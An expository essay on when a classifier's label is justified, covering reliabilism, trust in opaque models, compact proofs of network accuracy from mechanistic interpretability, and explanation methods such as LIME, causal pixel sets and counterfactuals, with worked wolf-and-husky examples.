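Developers can sometimes find the weak group without any causal explanation. Ferrario and colleagues include subgroup error rates in the evidence of reliability, because a good overall figure can hide failures in one subgroup. If the developers had recorded the background of every photograph, they could have compared the groups directly. But photographs differ in more ways than testers can record. A causal explanation helps them choose which differences to test, and the tests then measure the error rates.

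None of this gives reliabilists a general rule for choosing the right type of process. The choice between 91.1% and 69% depends on what the ranger knows about the photograph, and reliabilism was meant to make justification independent of what the believer knows.

### Trust without understanding

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose that people can trust a model they do not understand as long as it is reliable and justifiable. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

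Babic and colleagues' first example is paracetamol. Doctors and patients have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding is also not enough for trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces patients' chances of getting one by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

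The bioethicist Alex John London had already used aspirin and lithium to make a similar point about medical AI. Buijsman objects that doctors make decisions about drugs, whereas a classifier helps to make the decision, and that doctors can give reasons for what they prescribe. Yet one reason he mentions is that the treatment has worked for patients with similar symptoms, which is itself a track record. Grote's objection is stronger. Researchers often expect the results of a drug trial to hold outside the trial if it included all the relevant groups of patients, but a model's accuracy can fall sharply when a second hospital in the same city starts to use it. Paracetamol shows that a record can be enough, but a classifier's record is less likely than a drug's to hold in new settings.

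The second analogy is with a court of appeal. In many American federal appeals, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and examine the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion. They do not try to discover what actually led the trial judge to the decision, which he may not know himself. Babic and colleagues conclude that a decision needs good normative reasons, and that explanation tools are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot. (Whether a classifier has motivating reasons at all is disputed.) In the scheme, they require premises 2 to 4 but not premise 1.

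The analogy is incomplete, because a trial judge writes an opinion and a classifier may output only a label. Someone else then has to supply the reasons, and Babic and colleagues want that to be a person, not a program. If a zoologist can write that only wolves have such a snout, her argument supports the label "wolf" with or without the classifier. In other cases, no expert can write such an opinion. A network might predict a patient's death from a combination of thousands of medical record entries that no doctor could assess. Reviewers can then examine only the network's record of accuracy, and they again have to decide which rate applies.

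Babic and colleagues admit one exception. It would matter if the appeal judges learned that the trial judge had taken a bribe. Learning that a label depends on snow can matter in a similar way. It doesn't affect the zoologist's argument from the snout, but it undermines an argument from the classifier's record if the animal is standing on grass.

### From a justified system to a justified label

The main example in *Justifiability and AI* is an algorithm that ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants. It places 50 White patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. Tom, a Black patient ranked 57th, demands to know why. Babic and colleagues would answer him by considering how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he could expect to live, and whether the ranking respects principles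 such as ignoring race. They find it hard to see how this ranking could pass that test.

They then consider the defence that the same ranking might be acceptable if coin flips had produced it, because the procedure would be neutral. They doubt, though, that lotteries are a proper way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances. This defence depends on a causal fact, that chance really did produce the ranking. Causes also matter in another of their examples, in which a policy of treating the sickest patients in a flu outbreak leads to Black patients being refused treatment four times as often as White patients. This may be acceptable if the White patients are sicker, but not if doctors more often fail to detect the illness in Black patients. Telling which is the case requires finding out why the imbalance arose. That would take more than a list of outcomes, though not an account of every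 component in a network.

A fair procedure may be enough to justify Tom's place in a queue, but a factual label is different, because no procedure can make an animal a wolf. Babic and colleagues also discuss a network from Stanford that predicts whether patients will die within 3 to 12 months. In this case, the ethical case for using a system can differ in strength from the support for its labels. Suppose a hospital uses such a network to screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will die in that period. It labels 200 patients "will die", and 80 of them do. The network is right about these 80 and about the 780 survivors it did not flag, so its accuracy is 86%.

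If the hospital merely offers each flagged patient a conversation with a palliative care specialist, the benefits may easily outweigh the harms, which would ethically justify using the network. But 120 of the 200 labels are false, so on this record the label "will die" is right only 40% of the time and is not well supported for a flagged patient about whom nothing else is known. Conversely, as Babic and colleagues point out, it may be wrong to tell a patient a forecast even if it is well supported. Their proposal concerns trust in a model and the ethics of using it. Support for a single factual label has to come from the requirement of reliability, with a rate that fits the case.

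### What people ask for

People who receive an automated decision may care more about the system's purpose than about its mechanism or accuracy. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue for this in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, a position paper that draws on earlier studies and reports no new data. They argue that people tend to treat such systems as if they acted intentionally, and so ask why an outcome is right and whom it benefits. A list of influential features does not answer these questions. Kolářová and Schmude want institutions to also state the norms and values behind a system, and to justify both the system as a whole and individual outcomes.

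They illustrate this with a planned system for rating job seekers at the Austrian employment service. One sample text gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassifications could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development. A job seeker could use both texts to judge whether the service should have such a system, but neither gives her any reason to think that a rating of "poor prospects" is correct in her case.

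Kolářová and Schmude themselves warn that justifications without explanations can satisfy readers without giving them any true information about the system. For example, an institution that claims its algorithm ignores race needs causal evidence, because the claim is about what the algorithm's outputs depend on.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) asks whether institutions may use opaque systems for high-risk decisions. Buijsman separates this from the question of whether a belief in the output is justified, and does not claim that such a belief requires an explanation. His main argument is that a system's accuracy is a poor predictor of the accuracy of the people who use it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time.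 When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another study, recruiters with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than recruiters with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

Reliabilists can accept these findings. Ferrario and colleagues treat the person and the program together as the process whose reliability matters, so the relevant record is of their joint decisions. It is less clear that explanations would improve that record. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanations, such as scores for each feature's importance, have made little or no difference in experiments, although explanations designed for a particular task have reduced excessive reliance in a few studies.

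His other argument is that people who want to challenge a decision can use information about a system's goals and error rates to object to the system, but not to find out what went wrong in their own case. Even at 99% accuracy, one person in a hundred gets a wrong label and cannot show from the record that it is wrong.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from decisions that people are likely to contest. He describes a health insurer whose system scores each claim and automatically pays those above a threshold, while the company regularly checks the system's accuracy. The remaining claims go to employees, who assess them without advice from the system. The record of accuracy is enough to support the automatic payments, and rejected claimants can ask an employee for the reasons.

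## Can knowledge of a mechanism be turned into a proof that labels are correct?

A mathematical proof might turn knowledge of a mechanism into support for a label, because it can start from the network's weights and, unlike a record of accuracy, can cover every possible input.

The invented wolf classifier shows how knowing a mechanism can shorten a proof. With the weights swapped, its score is 3 · snout + 1 · snow − 2, and we can prove that it outputs "wolf" exactly when the snout is present. We could check all four combinations of snow and snout, but because snow adds at least 0 and at most 1, two checks are enough. With the snout, the score is at least 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and without it the score is at most 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. If the classifier instead took 20 background details that together always added between 0 and 1, there would be over two million possible inputs, but the same two checks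 would cover them all.

### Picking the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs of this kind for real but very small neural networks. Each network receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. This is a classification task with 64 labels and 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 networks, each on less than 2.5% of the possible lists. On average, the networks labelled 99.92% of all lists correctly.

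For each network they wanted a guaranteed minimum, b:

share of all lists labelled correctly ≥ b.

Their proofs have two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. They then run the calculation on one network's weights, and the result is b. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps in that run. (The general argument treats the weights as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues left this gap for later work.)

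An empty proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. At the other extreme, running the network on every list gives its exact accuracy. For lists of four, this takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ steps, or about 140 trillion, which is feasible. For lists of 20, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ steps, which is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

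To find a proof that needs less computation, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. They are one-layer transformers, a simplified version of the design used in most language models. An attention step gives each number in the list a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A copying step turns each number into scores for the 64 possible answers, and the network averages these scores using the attention weights. A direct path adds a small contribution from the last number in the list.

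The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in its value. In the list 20, 47, 50, 49, roughly 76% of the attention goes to the 50, 22% to the 49, 2% to the 47 and almost none to the 20. The copying step gives the highest score to whichever number it copies, except for numbers below about 7. The order of the list hardly matters, since average accuracy moved only from 99.92% to 99.93% when the researchers removed the part of attention that depends on position.

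### One proof, step by step

The more accurate of Gross and colleagues' two main shortcuts begins by replacing mixed lists with "pure" ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. For the list 12, 30, 50, 20, the network is right if 50 scores higher than every wrong answer. Attention produces a weighted average, and they prove that, for each wrong answer, attention's contribution to the gap between that answer's score and 50's lies between its contributions for the pure lists 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. If the network passes a suitably strict test on both pure lists, it must also be right about the mixed one.

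The next step of the proof handles order by working out the least favourable arrangement of a pure list, which avoids testing every arrangement. It also assumes that the small contribution from position takes its worst possible value. The resulting test may be stricter than any real list requires, but it is never too lenient.

The next step is to count the lists that the network is certain to label correctly. Suppose the largest of four numbers is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are both smaller than 50. Each of those two can take 50 values, and the 50 can be in any of the first three places, so there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such lists. The calculation tests 50 pure cases, one for each smaller value. If all of them pass, the network is certain to label all 7,500 lists correctly. If two values fail, the calculation certifies only the 3 × 48² = 6,912 lists that avoid both, and counts the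 other 588 as errors even though the network may get most of them right.

The calculation repeats this for every combination of largest number, last number and number of other entries, then adds up the certified lists and divides by 16,777,216. This takes 178,816 tests instead of nearly 17 million. Reusing intermediate results reduces the work much further, to an estimated 2²⁵ steps, about four million times fewer than running every list. The guaranteed accuracy averages 95.3%.

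### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

This proof uses little of what the researchers had learned. It relies on the network's division into separate paths and on the fact that order doesn't matter, but not on the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Proofs that are even shorter do use that last fact. They test all sufficiently small numbers as one group, using the worst case, and give up on lists in which another number comes too close to the largest. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including 100 variants of these shorter proofs.

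| Strategy | Estimated steps | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Test pure lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Test small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with attention and the direct path approximated | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last two strategies cost about the same here, but the approximations save work as the range of numbers grows.

The strongest guarantee in the table requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Such knowledge makes a guarantee possible when there are too many inputs to run them all. That guarantee is weaker because any simple description of the network leaves something out, and the guarantee must allow for the most errors the omitted parts could cause.

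Across all the strategies, using more of the explanation went with weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues found the opposite pattern within one type of proof, which treats attention as if it followed a single trend, rising with the size of the number. The guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to that trend, even though the proofs were equally long. The relationship was loose, with closeness to the trend accounting for at most 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

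*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade causal explanations by how much accuracy they can guarantee and how much work the guarantee takes. This is a demanding test of faithfulness because researchers have to set the unexplained parts of a network to whatever values would do the most harm, whereas they usually set them to zero or to an average value.

### Errors without structure

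In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the single trend describes attention very well. After they removed the main patterns, the remainder could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is too small to change which one scores higher.

But to find the figure of 1.85, they had to multiply four matrices together, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. If they measured the remainder in each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst case, in which the errors in one matrix line up with the errors in the next. The quickest such measurement gave a limit of 2,732. On this scale, 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart, so an error that large could reverse any comparison, and the proof would guarantee nothing. A cleverer method lowered the limit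 to 5.67 when they multiplied some of the matrices together, and to 97 when they didn't.

Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because they look like random noise and nobody has a short description of them. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from one part of a network to the next. To get around this, one could argue about the typical case instead of the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is looking for a similar approach. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an attempt to verify networks with a mathematical kind of "explanation". An argument about typical errors might be very good evidence that a network is accurate, but it would not be a proof.

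### Larger networks

The method also works well for longer lists. Gross and colleagues applied it to 604 more networks and, for lists of 20 numbers, guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. These were still one-layer networks that pick the largest number. Wu and colleagues later wrote proofs for networks that carry out group operations, which are rules for combining members of a set, such as adding hours on a clock face. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

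In all this work, someone had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* sets out a way to automate this and tries it on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with one shared list of features. The proof follows these features through the network and limits the error at each layer:

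error after a layer ≤ stretch × error before it + new error.

A layer's "stretch" is the most it can magnify a difference. If every layer could triple an error and added 0.1 of its own, the limit on the total error would grow from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers, regardless of the size of the actual errors.

The resulting bounds were meaningful within a single layer of one type but guaranteed nothing about the whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof follows only the strongest, which made up 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder differently raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. This should make later proofs tighter, but the remaining errors are far too large for a guarantee about the whole model.

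### A guarantee for one input

Even a good bound on average accuracy doesn't establish whether a particular label is correct. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still mislabel nearly 790,000 of the possible lists, and the percentage doesn't identify which ones.

The calculation behind the percentage is more informative because it certifies particular groups of lists. If a list belongs to a certified group, its label is right. Gross and colleagues point out that a separate bound for each group also lets them bound accuracy when some groups turn up more often than others, or when an adversary chooses the lists. A track record rarely provides such specific information. In this task, though, a certificate for a single list is of little use, since anyone can look at four numbers and see which is largest. It would be more useful for a question whose answer is well defined but takes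 a lot of work to find.

Some researchers certify the mechanism around a single input instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for proving statements about a transformer's attention that hold for every small change to an input within set limits. For example, the method can be used to check whether the parts of the input that receive the most attention stay the same. Proving that they do would make a causal explanation more secure, because it would no longer depend on one exact input, but it would not show that the label is correct. A classifier that attends to the snow in a photograph might keep doing so under every small change to the picture and still give the wrong label.

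### Wolves have no formal definition

All of Gross and colleagues' proofs depend on the definition of the largest number in a list as the member that no other member exceeds. A short program can find this number, so they can state what a correct label is in the same mathematical terms as the network's weights. In principle, their method applies to any aspect of performance that has a formal specification.

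The definition of "largest number" serves as the linking premise, but nobody can write down a similar definition of "wolf" for photographs, a formula that takes the pixels and returns the right answer for every picture. The prover therefore needs a substitute for that premise.

One possible stand-in for correctness is agreement with zoologists on a set of photographs they have already labelled. A proof could show that the network agrees with the zoologists on at least 95% of the set, but running the network and counting would be simpler, and neither method would cover any other photograph. The proof about the story-writing model uses the same kind of stand-in, because it concerns the model's errors on its training texts.

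Another candidate is a rule, such as "an animal is a wolf if and only if it has this shape of snout". We proved earlier that the altered wolf classifier follows this rule for every possible input. To conclude that the labels are correct, we would still need the linking premise about wolves' snouts. The proof was easy because we supplied "snout" as a 1 or a 0, but a real network receives pixels, and "these pixels show a snout of this shape" is as hard to define formally as "wolf".

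Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is harder still. Doctors confirm it by examining tissue under a microscope, and a photograph of the skin may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. If two moles look identical in photographs but only one is cancerous, no rule about pixels can label both correctly. A prover could at most show how often the network would be right if melanomas and harmless moles produced certain images with certain frequencies, and those frequencies would have to be measured in patients.

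## How can experts judge the features that a label depended on?

Dermatologists know a good deal about which marks on the skin go with melanoma, even though nobody can write a formula that picks out melanomas in photographs. If researchers can tell a dermatologist which part of a photograph produced the label "melanoma", she can judge whether that part is evidence of the disease. In the four-premise scheme, the explanation method supplies premise 1, that the label depended on feature F, and the expert supplies premise 3, that F is good evidence for the label. Premise 2 requires both, because the method marks a region of the picture and a person has to recognise what is in it.

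### How LIME scores the parts of a photograph

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an *attribution method*, which is a procedure that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME needs no access to a classifier's internals, so it works on any classifier that someone can run.

To explain the label on a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it looks for a simple formula that roughly reproduces the classifier's outputs:

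estimated probability of the label = w₁ · patch₁ + w₂ · patch₂ + …

Each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all copies of closeness × (classifier's probability − estimated probability)²

where closeness = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²). An unaltered copy has a closeness of 1, and copies that differ more from the original count for less. The researcher chooses σ, which sets how quickly closeness falls. The researcher also limits the number of patches in the formula, for example to ten, so that a person can take it in. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

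A simple formula may describe a network well enough for small changes to one photograph, even if no simple formula describes it across all photographs. For the invented wolf classifier and the photograph of a wolf in snow, the description is exact. If the output is 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "husky", greying out the snow always turns a 1 into a 0, and greying out the snout never changes the output. LIME therefore gives the snow a weight of 1 and the snout a weight of 0.

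Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words to label any book or DVD review, so that they knew in advance which words LIME should find. On average, it found over 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can establish premise 1 for simple classifiers, but researchers don't know in advance which features a large network uses.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal this, since every patch has the tint. If the classifier's behaviour is complicated even close to the original photograph, there may be no simple formula that fits it, though LIME can measure and report how badly its formula fits.

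### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Inception, a Google network already trained on other images, turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) learned to distinguish the two animals using these numbers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

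The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

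| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students needed LIME for premise 1, which fewer than half of them had guessed. They needed no help with premise 3, because anyone who knows a little about dogs knows that huskies go out in the snow. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without LIME, so some of the 13 extra students might have noticed the snow anyway.

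Later accounts do not always match the experiment. Zerilli, who also uses the case in a philosophical argument, describes a deep learning model that overfitted its training data, in which the wolf photographs "generally" had snow. In the original experiment, all the wolf photographs in the training data had snow, the part of the model that learned to tell wolves from huskies was not a deep network, and the researchers had planted the fault. Because the fault was planted, the experiment gives evidence that people can find such a fault with LIME's help, but little evidence of how often networks pick up such faults from ordinary photographs.

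Zerilli adds that the explanation provides everything needed to dismiss the label as unjustified. That is true only for someone who already knows about wolves and snow, and elsewhere in the same article he limits the value of such explanations to people with the relevant knowledge.

### Can people pick out the bad features?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two larger experiments in which they could check people's judgments against new data. The classifier (again not a neural network) sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly classified 94% of messages that were not in its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages came from the atheism group.

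Within those discussion groups, "Posting" was excellent evidence of atheism. To test the classifier elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each side. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not much better than guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the suspicious words by hand. It did worse on the original messages, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%.

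In the first experiment, crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from both versions and chose the version they expected to do better in the real world. They were good at picking the second version, even though the first was more accurate on the original messages.

In the second experiment, workers read explanations of the bad classifier and marked words for deletion. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, showed the results to new workers, and repeated the process for three rounds. Each worker took less than four minutes per round. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about these pages. With the better of two methods for choosing which messages to show, workers removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these.

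Here people with no training in machine learning supplied premise 3, and independent data confirmed that they were mostly right. But their task was much easier than judging whether a faint change in colour at the edge of a mole is a sign of cancer.

Some of the other evidence for LIME assumes that the expert judges features correctly. In one set of simulations, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and assumed that the simulated users could recognise all of them. These users were better at identifying which predictions to distrust with LIME than with the alternatives. The simulations tested how accurately LIME reports features, and the result would apply to doctors only if they could recognise bad features as reliably as the simulated users did.

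### Sufficient and necessary pixels

An expert also needs to know how the features combine, which LIME's scores do not always show. In the version of the wolf classifier described earlier, either snow or the snout is enough for "wolf". Suppose a new version needs both. Both versions label the wolf in snow "wolf". If LIME counts all four combinations equally and its formula includes a constant, it gives the snow and the snout 0.5 each in both versions. Weighting the copies by closeness changes the size of the scores, but the two features still get equal scores. An expert who sees only these scores cannot tell whether the classifier would label a husky in snow "wolf", which only the first version would do.

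Definitions from the theory of *actual causality*, which concerns what caused a particular event, can distinguish the two versions. This work relies on Joseph Halpern's account, in which X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, X and the outcome both happened. Second, the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were. Third, no smaller part of X meets the second condition on its own.

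*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to pixels. In its model of a photograph, each pixel is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives the original label. A set of pixels is *sufficient* if the classifier gives that label when only those pixels are visible. The paper defines an explanation as a sufficient set with no superfluous pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds *necessary* sets. A set is necessary if masking only those pixels changes the label, and *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary.

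| | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 · snow + 3 · snout − 2 | 3 · snow + 3 · snout − 4 |
| LIME's scores | snow 0.5, snout 0.5 | snow 0.5, snout 0.5 |
| Smallest sufficient sets | snow alone; snout alone | snow and snout together |
| Smallest necessary sets | snow and snout together | snow alone; snout alone |

A zoologist would object to the first version because snow alone is enough to produce "wolf". She could accept the label in the second version because the classifier never gives it without the snout.

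An image can have thousands of pixels, so nobody can test every set of them, and Kelly and Chockler prove that the general problem is intractable. Their program, ReX, approximates the answer. It ranks the pixels by an estimate of their causal influence, then adds them in that order to a blank image and removes them in the same order from the original. It stops when the classifier gives the original label to the image with added pixels and no longer gives it to the image with removed pixels.

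Kelly and Chockler ran ReX with three image networks on three standard collections of photographs. The sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image. When they ranked the pixels by LIME's scores instead, the sets averaged about 14%, so more of each set was superfluous. Chockler and colleagues report averages of 3% to 5% for ReX, smaller than for the other methods they tried that don't need access to the network's internals.

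Some of the results are easy for an expert to use. One network labelled a photograph "colobus", a kind of monkey. Masking the complete set, which lay around the muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The muzzle therefore made the difference between the two labels, and a zoologist can judge whether it is a good way to tell these monkeys apart.

Other results are harder to judge. The network labelled a photograph of a washbasin "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set alone produced the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. On average, ReX needed about 53% of an image to reproduce both the label and the original confidence. If 4% of the picture is enough for the label but half of it is needed for the confidence, it is unclear which of these two sets of pixels the expert should assess.

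The networks can also respond oddly to masked pictures. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a photograph that was sufficient for the label "ladybug". When they revealed a few more pixels, the network changed the label to a young newt, although it labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". So a set that is sufficient against a blank background may not be sufficient when part of the real background returns. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of explanation that has to hold for many different backgrounds, which would support premise 1 more firmly.

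Kelly and Chockler do not claim that their explanations are easier to understand than others. A sufficient set may be scattered dots in which nobody can recognise a property of the animal. Premise 1 is then fully precise, but the expert cannot reach premise 3 without premise 2.

### Counterfactuals without data behind them

Masking shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. A *counterfactual explanation* can show this by presenting a slightly changed version of the input that would have received a different label. A dermatologist who sees two versions of a mole, one labelled "harmless" and the other "melanoma", can look for the difference and ask whether it should affect the label.

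A classifier has to label every input, even those unlike anything in its training data, and its labels for those inputs may be accidents of training. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, worry that many counterfactual explanations rely on such inputs. They note that an explanation based on no existing medical cases would be useless to a doctor at best, and possibly dangerous.

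They therefore propose a condition that they call *ground-truth justification*. A counterfactual e is justified if the training data contain a correctly labelled example a with the same label as e, and if it is possible to change e gradually into a without the label ever changing on the way. Formally, there has to be a continuous path h from a to e such that

f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1,

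where f is the classifier, h(0) = a and h(1) = e. Since nobody can check every point on a path, Laugel and colleagues replace it with a chain of inputs, each less than a small distance ε from the next and all with the same label.

Their first test measures how common unjustified counterfactuals are. For a given input, they find the nearest correctly labelled training example with a different label, then generate many random inputs no further from the original input than this example is. They keep the inputs that get the example's label and check which of them they can link to the example by a chain. For those left over, they search further out, trying other training examples one by one. A group of inputs is unjustified if they cannot link it to any of these training examples.

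Their second test used only inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. For each input, they ran three existing methods for generating counterfactuals and checked the counterfactual each method produced.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Generated counterfactuals that failed, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 30% to 37% |
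| Artificial two-dimensional data, random forest | 37% | 17% to 33% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 0% to 16% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 0% to 7% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 2% to 6% |

The last column covers only the high-risk inputs, so it overstates how often the methods fail in general. None of the classifiers was a neural network, and the data were tables with few columns. Laugel and colleagues left images and other data with many dimensions for later work.

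An unjustified counterfactual may still be faithful, since the classifier really does give it the other label. Laugel and colleagues' condition concerns whether the training data support that label, which is a much weaker requirement than justification in the sense used here. In the invented wolf classifier, adding snow to a picture of a husky on grass raises the score from −2 to 1 and changes the label from "husky" to "wolf". If the training data include a correctly labelled wolf in snow, the husky's snout can be changed gradually into that wolf's. The score then rises from 1 to 2, so the label stays "wolf" throughout. The husky in snow is therefore a justified counterfactual by their definition, even though its label is wrong and snow is poor evidence of a wolf.

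The condition can still save experts time. If a counterfactual fails it, the label may be an accident, so an expert has little reason to judge whether the change makes medical sense. If the counterfactual passes, the expert still has to judge premise 3.

### What an expert's approval establishes

An expert who calls a feature medically acceptable usually means that it is evidence for the label. Premise 3 also depends on how strong that evidence is and how common the disease is. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" because a mole has an irregular edge, and a dermatologist approves of this feature. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have such an edge. The edge then multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.

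If half the moles in the test photographs are melanomas, an irregular edge raises the odds of melanoma from 1 to 3, a probability of 75%. In a clinic where one mole in 50 is a melanoma, it raises the odds from 1/49 to 3/49, a probability of about 6%. The dermatologist would approve of the feature in both cases, but on this evidence alone the label "melanoma" is well supported only for the test photographs. Expert review has to include these rates to support the label and not just the classifier's choice of feature.

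The expert also has to assess the feature that the classifier actually used. Zerilli gives the example of a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the program's outputs well, even though the program did not use race as an input. Zerilli thinks such an explanation would be misleading but also valuable, because it would reveal the connection with race. But an expert who assessed race as evidence would learn nothing about how well age or criminal history predicts reoffending.

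Some bad features are easy for experts to recognize. *Why Should I Trust You?* mentions a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. This would be hard to find from the data and predictions alone, but if an explanation listed the number, any doctor would know that it isn't a sign of disease.

### Rationalising and rejecting

Experts can misjudge premise 3 by accepting a feature that is poor evidence because they can think of a plausible explanation for it, or by rejecting a feature that is good evidence because they can't.

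Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the first mistake, apparently without meaning to. The Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They found this natural, and wrote that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even when the label is wrong, because the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so a fretboard is good evidence that the object is a guitar and very weak evidence that it is electric. The explanation seems sensible because the fretboard helps identify a guitar, which is easier than telling an electric guitar from an acoustic one.

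An expert asked whether a fretboard is a sign of an electric guitar is likely to say yes, even though acoustic guitars have fretboards too. One safeguard is to ask how much more often electric guitars have one than acoustic guitars do. Kelly and Chockler's method helps because it also finds the label the classifier gives the picture once the important pixels are removed, which gives the expert a specific alternative to compare.

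Doctors could explain the asthma pattern, but not every strange pattern has a known explanation. Like Selbst and Barocas, Zerilli warns against dismissing patterns only because they lack one. Chockler and colleagues say that an explanation that makes no sense may indicate a faulty classifier, but also that a good explanation should reveal the information a classifier uses, even if people don't find that information intuitive.

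The experiments with snow and religious words do not show how often people make this second mistake, because the researchers already knew that the suspicious features were bad. To measure it, researchers would need to show experts a feature that looks irrelevant but still predicts the label on new data, and count how many reject it.

There is also a more general reason to doubt how much experts gain from explanations. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper written with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, Jessica considers an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every feature relates to every outcome. If this person already had a patient's data, a list of important features would add nothing, because the list comes entirely from that data and the classifier's output, which is itself computed from the data.

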